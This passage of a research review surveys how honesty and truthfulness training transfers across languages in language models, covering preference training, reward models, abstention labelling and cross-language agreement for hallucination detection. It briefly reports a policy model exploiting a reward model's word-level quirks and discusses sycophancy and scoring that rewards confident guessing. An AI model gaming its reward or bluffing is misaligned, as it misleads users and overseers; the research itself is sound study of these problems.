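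| Trained and tested on the same benchmark in different languages | Average change (points) | Cases that improved (%) | Cases that fell by a point or more (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| TruthfulQA | +3.91 | 96.8 | 0.1 |
| Exam knowledge (Global-MMLU) | +0.69 | 58.7 | 21.5 |
| Science reasoning (ARC) | +0.41 | 66.5 | 2.3 |
| Everyday situations (HellaSwag) | −0.03 | 43.7 | 4.5 |

TruthfulQA transferred by far the best. Extra training alone doesn't explain the rise, because training on one of the other benchmarks in the same language changed TruthfulQA scores by −0.15 to −0.01 points on average. This comparison is close to the unrelated control but not perfectly matched, because the TruthfulQA runs trained on whole questions and answers, while the others trained only on the answer.

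It is less clear what transferred. A model could learn from Italian examples which patterns give away the correct answer options in TruthfulQA, and apply them in Spanish without becoming more truthful elsewhere. The training also taught models to produce correct answers whether or not they had known them, so it trained truthfulness at best, not honesty. Researchers could test whether truthfulness itself transfers by training on TruthfulQA in English and then checking free-text answers to new questions about local misconceptions in each language.

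The TruthfulQA figure is an average over all language pairs, and the published breakdown by pair averages all four benchmarks together. In that breakdown, English training raised scores by 2.4 points in Spanish, 1.8 in Chinese, 1.2 in Arabic and 0.9 in both Hindi and Bengali. TruthfulQA accounts for nearly four-fifths of the overall average, so its pattern is probably similar. Across the four benchmarks, training in another language produced about 62% of the gain from training in the tested language. Transfer was weakest in Bengali, and it may be weaker still in languages such as Khmer and Lao, which have less text than any of the eleven languages studied.

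### Preference training in English

Developers rarely train on TruthfulQA directly and more often rely on preferences between replies. A common method, direct preference optimisation (DPO), adjusts the model to increase

P = σ(β log[π(y<sub>+</sub>)/π<sub>0</sub>(y<sub>+</sub>)] − β log[π(y<sub>−</sub>)/π<sub>0</sub>(y<sub>−</sub>)])

Here y<sub>+</sub> is the preferred reply and y<sub>−</sub> is the rejected one. π is the probability that the model being trained gives a reply, and π<sub>0</sub> is the probability that the starting model gives it. β sets how strongly a change in these probabilities affects P, and σ again maps the result to a value between 0 and 1. P starts at 50%. If β is 1 and training doubles the probability of the preferred reply and halves that of the rejected one, P rises to 80%.

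*Implicit Cross-Lingual Rewarding for Efficient Multilingual Preference Alignment* (Yang, Wu and colleagues, 2025) reports results for a version of Llama 3 8B before and after DPO on English pairs. The researchers needed the model as a starting point for their own method, but the comparison is close to the ideal experiment. The table gives the model's length-adjusted win rate against GPT-4 Turbo, with GPT-4 as the judge.

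| Win rate (%) | English | Spanish | Russian | German | French |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 9.0 | 6.3 | 4.0 | 3.7 | 4.7 |
| After English DPO | 17.2 | 11.3 | 11.1 | 10.2 | 11.6 |

The other languages gained 61 to 86% as much as English. Truthfulness also rose, with the average MC2 score on TruthfulQA across the five languages going from 44.4% to 50.8%.

That average includes English, but English would have had to gain 32 points to account for the whole rise. Among the six pairs of models that Calvo Figueras and colleagues tested, the largest English gain on MC2 from all of post-training was 15 points. Even if English gained that much here, the other four languages gained about 4 points each on average. Some improvement almost certainly transferred, at least among high-resource European languages and on multiple-choice questions. However, the training pairs covered general requests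 rather than honesty, and the comparison did not include a copy of the model trained on unrelated English data.

### Reward models trained in English

Preference training often relies on a reward model, a second model that scores replies and stands in for human judges. Given two replies A and B, it estimates the chance that a person would prefer A as

P(A preferred) = σ(r(A) − r(B))

where r is the score. Only the difference matters. A reward model that scored every Danish reply five points too low would still rank Danish replies correctly against each other.

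In *Reuse Your Rewards* (2024), Wu, Balashankar and colleagues trained reward models on human ratings in one language and used them to improve summaries or chat replies in another. People preferred the improved model to the original in up to about 70% of comparisons. English was most often the best language for training the reward model.

A reward model trained on another language sometimes worked better than one trained on the same language. Wu and colleagues suspect that each reward model has quirks, such as giving higher scores to particular words, and that a model writing in the same language learns to exploit them. They found weak support for this, since word counts alone predicted the scores slightly better when the reward model scored text in its own language (R² of 0.65 against 0.63).

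*CROCO* (Zhang, Basirat and Elliott, May 2026) tested a modern version on EuroLLM-9B and a 3-billion-parameter Aya model. Each model wrote 64 replies to each translated request, and a reward model scored the replies. The reward model was built on the multilingual Qwen3-8B but trained only on English preferences. The researchers paired the highest-scoring reply, as the preferred one, with a rejected reply that scored about two standard deviations below the average. They then ran DPO on these pairs.

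After training on seven languages together, EuroLLM matched or beat its original score on language and knowledge tests in six of the languages, though no gain exceeded 1.2 points. On open-ended requests, an AI judge preferred its new answers in 54 to 58% of comparisons. The same judge preferred the trained Aya model's answers in 55 to 66% of comparisons, but a second judge put that model slightly below the original Aya in Danish and English.

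In this setup, only the preferences were in English, while the model was still trained on its own replies in every language. A separate comparison of EuroLLM versions comes closer to testing zero-shot transfer.

| Change in test score (points) | Danish | German | Spanish | French | Italian | Dutch |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO on English replies only | +1.8 | +0.9 | +0.2 | +0.2 | −0.7 | −0.1 |
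| DPO on replies in the tested language | +1.0 | +1.0 | −1.3 | +0.6 | +3.6 | +0.2 |

Training in the tested language did better on average than training in English (0.9 points against 0.4), but only because of Italian. Across the other five languages, English training did slightly better.

Other results are less encouraging. Yang and colleagues used the probabilities of their English-trained model as a reward and compared its choices with GPT-4o's on 100 pairs per language. The two agreed on 71% of English pairs but only 54–57% of pairs in four other languages. Random guessing would give 50%. Giving the reward model the English version of the request raised agreement to 61–69%.

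Lower-resource languages may need more than English preference data. Lee, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Language Chain in Alignment*, ran ordinary DPO on English preference pairs together with their translations. In Swahili and Bengali, all three of the resulting models lost more often than they won against versions without preference training.

### Helpful answers and honest ones

A preference for helpful answers is weak evidence about honesty. The tests in *CROCO* cover reading, knowledge, common sense, grammar, coding, creative writing and mathematics, but none checks whether a model admits ignorance or keeps a correct answer under pressure. A reward model could pass them all and still score a fluent made-up answer above "I don't know".

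A model can also score well on truthfulness in several languages but express doubt less readily in some of them. Gemma 2 27B did well on TruthfulQA in every language that Calvo Figueras and colleagues tested, but its English answers were longer and more careful. They asked it who wrote "You cannot find peace by avoiding life". In English, it replied that people often attribute the line to Virginia Woolf, but without definitive proof. In Spanish, it named Woolf without qualification, and in Basque, it named the psychologist Abraham Maslow. If the model represents the same doubt in all three languages, it left that doubt out of its Spanish and Basque answers.

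Training in English can also change values other than helpfulness in other languages, sometimes for the worse. *Helpfulness Hurts* (2026) fine-tuned a model on English data only and measured compassion in many languages. Training on Dolly, a set of helpful answers, cut the score from 61.9% to 18.7% in Portuguese and from 60.0% to 17.8% in Vietnamese. English coding data caused no such drop. Unlike most of the other studies, this one compared different kinds of English data, but it used only 84 non-English questions in total and measured compassion rather than honesty. *Who Bridges Safety?* (2026) found that refusals of harmful requests didn't carry over reliably to other languages when the training used only high-resource ones.

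In a small direct test, researchers could collect questions in each language that a language model can't answer, and pair an admission of ignorance with a confident made-up answer for each one. They could then count how often an English-trained reward model prefers the admission. The test should also include questions that the language model can answer.

### Abstention and sycophancy

No published study seems to have trained a model only in English to admit ignorance and then tested it in other languages. A 2024 survey, *Know Your Limits*, lists multilingual abstention among the areas that need more research. Also in 2024, Feng and colleagues found that existing abstention methods did 8.4% worse on average in low-resource languages, but this comparison doesn't measure the effect of English training. Kyriakou and colleagues applied a French confidence probe to Spanish and Russian, and their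 results suggest that a model could decide when to abstain using a signal partly shared across languages. It is unknown whether English training would teach a model to do this in a low-resource language such as Khmer.

The best available evidence that resistance to sycophancy can transfer across languages is Ranaldi and Pucci's report that training on English examples also helped in other languages. But their figures are averages across languages, which can hide a failure in the weakest ones, and the result still needs a comparison with copies trained on unrelated English conversations. Pokharel and Agrawal changed only the prompt, so their results can't show how training transfers. Shah and colleagues found more sycophancy in languages almost absent from post-training, which could reflect either weak transfer or poor comprehension.

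The missing experiment needn't be expensive. Dymkiewicz and colleagues' main study took 1,188 training runs, one for each combination of nine models, four benchmarks, eleven languages and three random seeds. Their whole project used about 1,400 GPU-hours, little more than an hour per run. At that scale, writing and checking the Khmer test questions would probably cost more than the computing.

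## Building honesty training data in several languages

If English training leaves a model less honest in Khmer, translating the English examples may not fix the problem. "I don't know" is the right answer only where the model doesn't know, and what it knows can vary between languages. A correct translation of a good honesty example can therefore be a bad example, though for most skills it would be another good one.

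### Setting labels for each language

Suppose a developer tests a model on four questions in English and Khmer. The model answers one correctly in both languages, one only in English, one only in Khmer and one in neither.

| Question | Known in English | Known in Khmer | Right Khmer label | Translated English label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| What is the capital of Canada? | Yes | Yes | Answer | Answer |
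| Who designed a certain courthouse in Ohio? | Yes | No | "I don't know" | Answer |
| Which river runs past a certain Cambodian village? | No | Yes | Answer | "I don't know" |
| What did Shakespeare eat on his tenth birthday? | No | No | "I don't know" | "I don't know" |

Half of the translated labels are wrong. The courthouse example may teach the model the missing name, but examples like it also teach the model to answer confidently when it can't recall a fact in Khmer, which will happen with thousands of other facts. The village example teaches it to decline a question that it could have answered.

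Translated labels do more damage when the gap in a model's knowledge between languages is larger. If a model can answer 80 of 100 questions in English and 30 of those 80 in Khmer, labels translated from English will be wrong for 50 Khmer questions, and all 50 will encourage the model to guess.

Labels should teach a model to decline exactly when its own answer would be wrong, which is the rule behind the abstain accuracy that Sun and colleagues measure. To apply it, a developer can sample the model's answers to each training question in each language, as when building a test. The developer then labels the questions the model knows in that language with an answer and the rest with an admission of ignorance.

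These labels go out of date. If later training helps the model recall more facts in Khmer, the model may still decline questions it can now answer, so it makes sense to improve recall before labeling.

Another option is to score the model's replies during training. *Honesty over Accuracy* (2025) uses a marking scheme like that of some abstention tests, where wrong answers lose points and "I don't know" scores zero. The developer needs a reference answer to each question but doesn't have to decide in advance what the model knows in Khmer, because the score depends on the model's reply during training.

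### A few languages or many

In 2024, Liu and colleagues tried to make models more truthful in nine languages by training on only a few of them. Their method, FaMSS, has four steps:

1. Feed the model parallel sentences and measure how far apart its hidden states are for each pair of languages. Use the layer where the average distance is smallest (layer 14 in Gemma 7B).
2. Group the languages that are closest together.
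3. Fine-tune a copy of the model on each language and calculate how much closer this brings all the languages to English.
4. Take the best language from each group and train the model to translate English text into it.

The score in the third step is

TC<sub>l</sub> = Σ<sub>l′</sub> [D(English, l′) − D<sub>l</sub>(English, l′)]

where D is the distance before training and D<sub>l</sub> is the distance after training on language l. Suppose training on German brings German 0.3 closer to English and French 0.1 closer, but moves Chinese 0.1 further away. German then scores 0.3.

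The method used German, Chinese and Arabic. The training data contained about 20,000 items, mostly factual passages from Wikipedia with their translations. About a tenth was ordinary English text, included to preserve the model's existing knowledge.

| Average over nine languages (%) | Truthful and informative, before | After | Informative but false, before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 31.5 | 37.4 | 39.9 | 45.1 |
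| Mistral 7B | 28.5 | 31.0 | 33.8 | 32.8 |
| Gemma 7B | 22.2 | 31.9 | 20.7 | 23.8 |

*The last two columns are the share of informative answers minus the share that were both truthful and informative.*

Llama gave about 11 more informative answers per 100 questions, six of them truthful and five false. The training mostly made it answer more often. That may help someone who wants information, but it is weak evidence of greater honesty.

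The choice of languages made a large difference for Gemma. Training on all eight languages other than English raised its score to only 26.3%, compared with 31.9% for the chosen three. Gemma scored 45.9% in German after training on three languages and 26.6% after training on eight, although the German data hadn't changed. Liu and colleagues conclude that languages interfere with each other. Training on French, for instance, brought French closer to English but moved Chinese further from it. Chance probably plays a part too, because the average doesn't fall steadily as languages are added (28.4% with four, 29.3% with five).

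Preference training gave a different result. In *RLHF Can Speak Many Languages*, Dang, Kreutzer and colleagues (2024) trained Aya 23 8B on 50,000 requests, either all in English or divided equally among five languages. In languages absent from the training data, the new model's win rate against the original was 54.9% with five languages and 46.3% with English alone. Under DPO, dividing the same 50,000 requests among all 23 of Aya's languages also gave a higher average win rate than English alone (47.0% compared with 43.3%).

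The two studies disagree less than they seem to. Both found that training on a handful of varied languages improves results in languages outside the training data. Aya already had instruction training in all 23 languages, so preference training didn't have to align them, whereas Liu and colleagues started from base models. Dang and colleagues also measured the general quality of replies, which may be easier to improve in many languages at once than truthfulness.

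To make preference pairs, the researchers had one model answer each request in English and machine-translated its reply, while another model replied directly in the target language. The translated reply was the worse one in 91% of pairs, so the model trained on them learned to avoid text that sounds translated. In honesty data, if a developer translates the admissions of ignorance but has the confident answers written directly in Khmer, the model may learn to prefer one style of Khmer without learning when to admit ignorance. Both replies in a pair should therefore be produced the same way.

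### Translated questions without answers

Xiao and colleagues used even simpler data. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5 and Llama 3.1 models to translate questions, for example from Khmer into English. Some of the questions were about things that don't exist, but the training data had no answers or labels showing which questions were unanswerable.

Probes then separated true premises from false ones more accurately. In Qwen2.5-7B's best layer, average accuracy rose by 2.3 points to 88%, and it also rose for languages outside the training pair. In the upper layers of Llama 3.1 8B, where probes had transferred poorly, accuracy rose by more than 10% after training on Khmer–Thai or Lao–English pairs.

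This method doesn't require anyone to label what the model knows. But the measurements come from probes, and a model can represent a false premise without mentioning it in its answer. Researchers could ask the fine-tuned models the false-premise questions directly, especially in Lao, where Qwen2.5-7B corrected almost none. Comparing these models with ones trained to translate ordinary sentences would show whether using unanswerable questions makes a difference.

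### Rewarding right answers in twelve languages at once

*PolyFact* (June 2026) tests whether training a model on the same facts in several languages makes it recall them more consistently. The researchers took facts from Wikidata and used Gemma 3 27B to write each one as a multiple-choice question in 12 languages, including English, Chinese, Bengali and Swahili. The wrong options were of the same type and similar length as the right one. GPT-4o then checked the questions against the web, and its judgments matched those of human annotators 91% of the time. Further checks removed questions that gave away their answers. The final dataset kept 58,807 of about 100,000 candidate facts.

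Their main method is reinforcement learning, in which a model tries a question several times and training makes the better attempts more likely. One attempt consists of 12 separate answers to the same question, one per language. Its reward is

R = Σ<sub>l</sub> r<sub>l</sub> + b

where r<sub>l</sub> is 1 for the right option in language l, 0 for a wrong option and −0.5 for an answer that isn't on the list. The bonus b is 1 if all 12 answers are right and 0 otherwise. The model makes eight attempts, and training compares their rewards within one pooled group instead of treating each language separately.

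If one attempt is right in all 12 languages and another picks a wrong option only in Swahili, their rewards are 13 and 11, so getting the last language right is worth twice as much as getting any other right. The researchers say that pooling concentrates training on facts that the model answers inconsistently across languages. Under the published formula, however, a model that is always right in English and always wrong in Swahili gets the same total every time, so it learns nothing from that fact. To learn from it, the model has to get the Swahili answer right at least once in eight attempts.

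The researchers compared this method with three others. Supervised fine-tuning trains the model on the right answer in each language separately. DCO trains it to give matching probabilities to the options across languages. CM-Align trains it to favor answers that agree with its own English answers. They ran the comparison on two 7-billion-parameter models: OLMo 2, which learned mostly from English text, and Qwen 2.5, which is more multilingual.

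| Change from the starting model (points) | Multiple choice, high-resource languages | Consistency (RankC) | Free recall, trained languages | Free recall, other languages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **OLMo 2, start** | 46.7 | 57.3 | 24.6 | 13.3 |
| Supervised fine-tuning | +4.1 | −0.6 | +1.3 | −0.3 |
| DCO | +0.9 | +5.9 | +6.3 | +4.0 |
| CM-Align | +3.1 | +1.6 | +11.8 | +8.9 |
| Pooled rewards | +2.7 | −0.1 | +8.4 | +5.9 |
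| **Qwen 2.5, start** | 54.2 | 62.4 | 47.7 | 35.8 |
| Supervised fine-tuning | +6.9 | +3.3 | +2.8 | +4.1 |
| DCO | +5.2 | +5.9 | −0.6 | +0.1 |
| CM-Align | +2.9 | +1.1 | +5.6 | +3.2 |
| Pooled rewards | +5.2 | +1.6 | +9.4 | +8.2 |

Supervised fine-tuning did best on questions like those in the training data but added little in free recall, where the model must answer without being given options. DCO made the rankings of options most consistent but did not improve free recall in Qwen. Even with DCO, Qwen answered only about 12% of the facts correctly in all 12 languages. In free recall, which is closest to ordinary use, CM-Align worked best for the English-centred model and pooled rewards worked best for the multilingual one. Perhaps English answers are a useful guide only when English is by far the model's strongest language.

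Free recall also improved in most languages that weren't in the training data, including Catalan, Dutch and Vietnamese. The researchers say pooled rewards narrow the spread between OLMo's strong and weak languages, but this is true mainly in relative terms. English rose by about 11 points, Japanese by 9 and Chinese by 5, so English moved further ahead of both.

None of this trains honesty, because a model would lose half a point for answering "I don't know", which isn't among the options, but loses nothing for a wrong guess. To train honesty with the same facts, one could use the scoring from *Honesty over Accuracy* in each language and drop the bonus, which favours models that guess in their weakest languages.

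### Transferring only the evidence that a claim is true

Srey, Lucas and colleagues (2026), in *Truth in Contrast*, used English to improve a model's judgement of claims in Hindi and German without labelling any claims in those languages. They first measured how much more probable the model finds a claim when the prompt asks for a factual statement than when it asks for a false one:

E(y) = log q(y | factual) − log q(y | not factual)

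Here y is the claim and q is the probability the model gives it, adjusted for length. A positive E counts as evidence that the claim is true. The model was then fine-tuned so that E for a Hindi claim matched E for its English translation.

Suppose the two logarithms are −2.0 and −2.6 for an English claim, so E is 0.6, and −3.1 and −3.2 for its Hindi version, so E is 0.1. Training might move the Hindi values to −2.9 and −3.5. E is then 0.6 in both languages, but the Hindi sentence as a whole is still less probable than the English one. A stricter version of the training forces both Hindi values to match the English ones.

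| AUROC, true against false claims (%) | Before | Difference matched | Both values matched |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-4B, Hindi | 57.0 | 70.5 | 57.1 |
| Qwen3.5-4B, German | 85.0 | 87.4 | 75.9 |
| Qwen3.5-2B, Hindi | 51.4 | 57.1 | 50.6 |
| Qwen3.5-2B, German | 77.4 | 82.2 | 69.9 |

In the larger model, matching the difference closed 44% of the gap between Hindi and English (87.9%). Matching both values didn't help in Hindi and made results worse in German, probably because the probability of a sentence also depends on how common its words are and how the model splits them into tokens.

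The larger model's Hindi biographies also improved. The share of claims that were correct rose from 27.5% to 32.9%, and the average number per person rose from 3.2 to 3.6. Matching both values gave a similar share (32.4%) but only 2.7 correct claims per person, because the biographies became shorter.

Srey and colleagues call this a proof of concept. They trained a separate set of parameters for each topic, so they didn't test whether the benefit carries over to new subjects. They also wrote biographies of only 50 people. The method copies English mistakes into other languages, much as translated labels do. If the model is wrongly unsure of a fact about a Cambodian village in English, training would make it unsure in Khmer too.

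### How many examples are enough

Du and colleagues (November 2026) provide the best evidence on how much training data to use, from 81 training runs. They fine-tuned three base models of 27 to 31 billion parameters to choose among fixed options, usually with 24,000 training items. In one set of runs, they replaced some of the English items with items in one other language.

| Accuracy compared with English (points) | No items in the language | 2,000 items | 8,000 items |
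|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.8, Tamil | −19.6 | −13.9 | −11.9 |
| Qwen3.8, Swahili | −11.9 | −9.2 | −8.7 |
| Qwen3.8, Thai | −8.2 | −5.8 | −5.9 |
| Qwen3.8, Vietnamese | −3.4 | −3.1 | −2.4 |
| Gemma 4, Tamil | −4.6 | −4.8 | −5.4 |
| Gemma 4, Swahili | −6.5 | −6.7 | −6.0 |

Du and colleagues treat differences below 1.5 points as noise. By that standard, the training data helped Qwen3.8 in Tamil, Swahili and Thai, where its scores had started far below its English score, and didn't help Gemma 4 at all. The first 2,000 Tamil items recovered 5.7 points, and the next 6,000 recovered only 2.0.

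Training on 11 other languages, without any Tamil data, reduced Qwen3.8's Tamil deficit from 19.6 to 16.6 points. Tamil items about topics and users' intentions worked about as well as Tamil items about logic and cause.

The base model mattered more than the data. Before any fine-tuning, Gemma 4 was less accurate in Tamil than in English by 3.9 points and Qwen3.8 by 21.4. Du and colleagues describe a minimum gap, set by the base model, that training couldn't reduce. Their comparison suggests that this minimum also depends on the training. Their best Qwen3.5 run, with 12 times the usual data, was still 9.6 points behind in Tamil, but models that other developers had built on Qwen3.5 with unpublished data were only 4.6 points behind.

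Tuning improved calibration, the match between confidence and accuracy, more readily than accuracy itself. Gemma 4's average calibration error outside English fell from 17.1% to about 10%, while its accuracy gap with English hardly changed. In these models at least, much of the improvement in calibration carried over from English data. Before tuning, Qwen3.8's overconfidence was 2.5 points higher outside English than in English. Training on English alone cut this gap to 0.9 points, and training on 13 languages did no better (1.0).

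The runs also tested whether skills learned in English carry over to Tamil. English mathematics examples raised Qwen3.8's Tamil mathematics score from 55.7% to 84.3%. If admitting ignorance carries over in the same way, English examples could teach it, and a few thousand Tamil items of any kind could improve the model's Tamil. This is only a hypothesis, because choosing an option is simpler than deciding whether to answer. The hypothesis also doesn't extend to facts. *CCL-XCoT* (2025) reports that fine-tuning on specialised English material did not carry over effectively to answers in other languages.

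### What the training can damage

Training on English data can harm a skill the model already has in another language. After Qwen3.8 was trained on English examples of judging whether a text is relevant to a query, its accuracy on the same task in Tamil fell from 93.7% to 67.0%. Its English accuracy stayed within 3 points of the original, so a developer testing only in English would have missed the drop in Tamil. Replacing 2,000 training examples with Tamil examples from other tasks raised Tamil accuracy only to 72.0%.

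Parallel text can also do harm. Before some of its runs, *PolyFact* trained both models further on 235 million tokens of translated talks and other parallel sentences. In the languages used for training, this lowered free recall by 7.5 points in OLMo and 8.8 in Qwen. OLMo's multiple-choice scores on the same kind of facts barely changed, so it had probably kept the facts but become worse at producing them.

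Adapting a model to one language can also make it decline to answer too often in that language. Zoumpoulidi and colleagues found this in a French version of Llama as well as the Greek one.

Training that draws every language towards English can also produce answers that are wrong for the user's country. *Rethinking Cross-Lingual Alignment* (Han, Agrawal and Briakou, 2025) gives the example of a user who asks for the emergency number. A model that has learned to give the same answer in every language might say 911 to someone in a country that uses another number.

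One study tested four methods on Gemma 3 12B in Spanish, Indonesian, Korean, Greek, Chinese and Arabic. The first fine-tunes the model on translated instructions, and the second also brings the middle-layer hidden states of translations closer together. The third trains the model to prefer a reply in the language of the request over the same reply in another language. The fourth uses activation steering to make the hidden states more like English ones. All four raised average accuracy on shared knowledge, by 0.3 to 2.3 points, but lowered it on questions about everyday local customs. The preference method, for example, gained 1.9 points on shared knowledge and lost 3.4 on local customs. The three methods that involved training also made the model choose British or American answers more often.

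Some of the local knowledge remained in the models. Steering the hidden states towards local answers recovered part of the loss. This worked best at layer 28 of 48, deeper than the best layer for shared knowledge (layer 20). But the strongly aligned models didn't recover fully.

The size of the loss depends on what counts as a right answer. Han and colleagues removed the country from each question and expected the model to infer it from the language, so the only correct answer to a question in Spanish was the one for Spain, even if the user might live elsewhere. When asked for an emergency number, an honest model should say which country it is assuming, or ask which country the user means. The shift towards British and American answers is harder to defend, because a question in Korean is poor evidence that the user is in the United States.

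### A procedure for choosing languages and amounts

1. Test several base models in every language the product will support, before any fine-tuning. Switching to a stronger base may do more than any data the developer could collect.
2. Train on English honesty examples first, then measure bluffing and needless abstention in each language. Where both rates are close to the English ones, more data probably isn't needed, but keep the test.
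3. Sort the remaining languages into groups by family and script, or by the distance between their hidden states. Try one language from each group, then compare the result with training on all of them.
4. Improve recall before setting the labels. For a model trained mostly on English, use its English answers as a guide, checking them first. For a more multilingual model, try pooled rewards.
5. Set the labels by sampling the model's answers in each language, and repeat this after any training that changes what it can recall. Include questions it should answer as well as questions it should decline.
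6. Start with about 2,000 examples in each chosen language, and try 500 and 8,000 in one of them to see whether the amount matters. The figure comes from models choosing among options, so abstention may need more or less.
7. Keep some English examples and ordinary text in the mix. Add questions about local facts that speakers of each language have written, and leave any question whose answer depends on the country out of rewards for consistency.
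8. After training, repeat the tests in all languages, including those left out of the training data, and check local knowledge and unrelated skills too. Run the training at least three times with different random seeds before crediting a small gain to the choice of languages.

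## Using disagreement between languages to detect hallucination

Training a model to be honest in more languages requires data and access to its weights. A less demanding approach is to ask the model the same question in several languages without changing it. If its errors in those languages are at least partly independent, matching answers are evidence of truth and conflicting answers are a reason to abstain.

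Comparing answers between languages grew out of a weakness in self-consistency checks, which repeat a question in one language and treat varying answers as a sign of hallucination. These checks can miss a hallucination if the model repeats the same wrong answer. In an example from *SAC3* (2023), a model denied that 3691 is prime, but when the question was reworded, it answered that the only factors are 3691 and one. *SAC3* therefore compares answers across rewordings and across models. Translating a question changes its wording more drastically than rephrasing it in the same language.

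### The procedure

1. Translate the question into the other languages. If the answer depends on the country, name the country.
2. Ask each version in a separate conversation, so that the model can't see its other answers.
3. Translate the answers back into the user's language.
4. Group the answers that mean the same, and calculate the share in the largest group.
5. Give that group's answer if the share is above a threshold, and abstain otherwise. Choose the threshold on questions with known answers, and check it on different ones.

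If a model answers "Ottawa" in three languages and "Toronto" in a fourth, agreement is 75%. The model gives a final answer if the threshold is 70% and abstains if it is 80%.

### How much depends on independence

Suppose a model answers 1,000 four-option questions in three languages and gets 80% right in English, 70% in French and 60% in Hindi. If its errors are independent, it is right in all three languages on 0.8 × 0.7 × 0.6 = 33.6% of the questions, or 336. It is wrong in all three on 0.2 × 0.3 × 0.4 = 2.4%, or 24. If its wrong answers are spread evenly over the three wrong options, all three languages give the same wrong answer on one in nine of those 24 questions, or about 3. Unanimous answers are therefore right about 336 times out of 339.

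Now suppose the model has also learned some misconceptions that produce the same wrong answer in every language. Its accuracy in each language stays the same, and its other errors are still independent.

| Questions with a shared misconception | Questions on which all three languages agree | Right when they agree (%) | English answer right when they don't (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 339 | 99 | 70 |
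| 50 | 424 | 88 | 74 |
| 100 | 516 | 80 | 80 |
| 150 | 615 | 76 | 87 |

When 100 of the model's English errors, or half of them, are shared misconceptions, agreement no longer helps separate right English answers from wrong ones. When 150 are shared, the English answer is more likely to be right if the languages disagree. The languages also agree more often as agreement becomes less informative, so a high rate of agreement does not show that the answers are reliable.

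Real models fall between these cases. *Complementing Self-Consistency with Cross-Model Disagreement for Uncertainty Quantification* (2026) warns that disagreement between models understates uncertainty if they learned from similar data, and one model's answers in several languages have far more in common than similar training data. Piratla and colleagues also found that a model's confidence is correlated across languages. When its answers varied little in the source language, it usually gave the same answer in the others. Repeating a question in one language may therefore reveal much of the same uncertainty as asking it in several.

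### MKA

*MKA* (Duwal, 2025) tested a version of this procedure on five open models: Aya Expanse 8B, Qwen 2.5 7B, and Gemma 2 with 2, 9 and 27 billion parameters. Each model answered 200 translated exam questions in each of six languages. Each question was also translated into a set of six helper languages, which were all high-resource (such as German and Chinese), all mid-resource (such as Greek and Hindi) or all low-resource (such as Nepali and Zulu). The model NLLB translated both to and from the helper languages.

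MKA doesn't sort the answers into groups. It picks the back-translated answer whose spelling is most like the others on average, then calculates its confidence:

c = (1/(n − 1)) Σ<sub>i</sub> w<sub>i</sub> cos(e<sub>s</sub>, e<sub>i</sub>)

Here n is the number of answers, e<sub>s</sub> is a vector (a list of numbers) representing the meaning of the chosen answer, and e<sub>i</sub> is the corresponding vector for each of the others. The cosine is 1 when two vectors point in the same direction. The weight w<sub>i</sub> is 1.5 if the cosine is above 0.8 and 1 otherwise, so close matches count more. MKA abstains if c is below a cutoff, which ranged from 0.58 to 0.70 depending on the model.

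The main measure, effective accuracy, is abstain accuracy (the share of questions the model either answers correctly or justifiably abstains from) multiplied by the share of questions it answers. Without MKA, the models answer every question, so effective accuracy equals ordinary accuracy.

| Best effective accuracy (%) | Without MKA | With MKA | Relative change (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bengali | 24.5 (Qwen 2.5 7B) | 42.0 (Gemma 2 27B) | +71.2 |
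| Indonesian | 43.5 (Aya, Gemma 2 27B) | 52.8 (Gemma 2 27B) | +21.4 |
| Swahili | 28.5 (Aya) | 34.2 (Aya) | +20.1 |
| English | 62.0 (Gemma 2 27B) | 71.6 (Gemma 2 27B) | +15.5 |
| Japanese | 51.5 (Aya) | 45.5 (Gemma 2 27B) | −11.6 |
| Yoruba | 39.0 (Aya) | 29.4 (Aya) | −24.6 |

The Bengali gain is less impressive than it looks because it comes from comparing two different models. Without MKA, Gemma 2 27B scored 15.5% in Bengali, well below the 25% expected from guessing. The model may often have failed to give a usable answer, or the automatic scoring may have missed correct answers.

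Effective accuracy also rewards poorly judged abstention. A model that gets 15.5% of its answers right would score about 26% if it declined 40% of the questions at random. Yet a model that answered exactly the questions it knew would gain nothing over one that guessed at the rest. If it knew 62% of the answers, it would score only 62%, even though it was right to decline the others.

English is the most convincing case. Both scores come from the same model, and under this measure, abstention alone could have raised the score from 62.0% to at most 65.6%. The answers MKA selected must therefore have been right more often than the model's own English answers. However, Duwal chose each model's cutoff using the same questions that were scored, and with 200 questions the margin of error is roughly 6 or 7 points.

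Duwal attributes the loss in Yoruba to poor translation. On a standard quality measure, NLLB scores 13.8 when translating from English into Yoruba and 37.9 into Swahili. The loss in Japanese depends on the model. Aya fell from 51.5% to 35.8% at best, while Gemma 2 27B hardly changed.

### Comparing the surprise of different models

*Ask a Local* (Creo, Cerezo-Costas and colleagues, 2025) compared small models, each trained on a single language. Its example is the false claim that the last Habsburg king was Philip II of Spain. Most models should treat this as plausible, but one trained on Spanish was probably trained on more text about Charles II, so it should give the word "Philip" a lower probability than the others do.

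A model's surprise at a word is high when it gives the word a low probability. All the models read the same text, without translation. Llama 3.1 8B estimates how relevant each language is to the question, and the researchers use these estimates as weights to calculate a "local" and a "foreign" level of surprise. Each word then gets a score:

H = β × D(local, foreign) + (1 − β) × average surprise

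where D measures how far the two levels diverge. Tuning on English examples set β at about 0.5. Llama then expands each word with an above-average score into a phrase, which the method flags as false.

The researchers compared the phrases the method flagged with those people had marked in 14 languages. Overlap is the amount of text that both marked, divided by the amount that either marked. If people marked 20 characters and the method marked 30, with 10 in common, the overlap would be 10/40, or 0.25. The measured overlap was 0.42 in Italian, 0.38 in Catalan, 0.30 in English, 0.24 in Spanish and 0.13 in Mandarin.

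These are weak results, because flagging every word gets about 0.3 and other systems reach about 0.6. The method's scores still carry some information, since their rank correlation with the human labels was 0.42 in Italian and 0.38 in Catalan, compared with 0 for flagging every word.

The method also has a narrow range of uses. A Spanish model that can't read Hindi can't catch a mistake about Spanish kings in a Hindi text. Creo and colleagues also caution that languages don't correspond neatly to countries.

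### Agreement as a training signal

Agreement can also serve as a reward during training, so the developer doesn't need to know the right answers. Elhady, Agirre and Artetxe (2026), in *Cross-lingual Self-Consistency for Multilingual Reasoning with Language Models*, had Qwen 2.5 models translate 1,000 English mathematics problems into other languages and answer each version 32 times. The reward for an answer y is

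R = log q(y)

where q(y) is the share of answers that equal y. The researchers calculated this share within the same language, in English only, or over all languages together. If 60% of all the answers are 12 and 10% are 15, the rewards are −0.5 and −2.3, so training makes 12 more likely.

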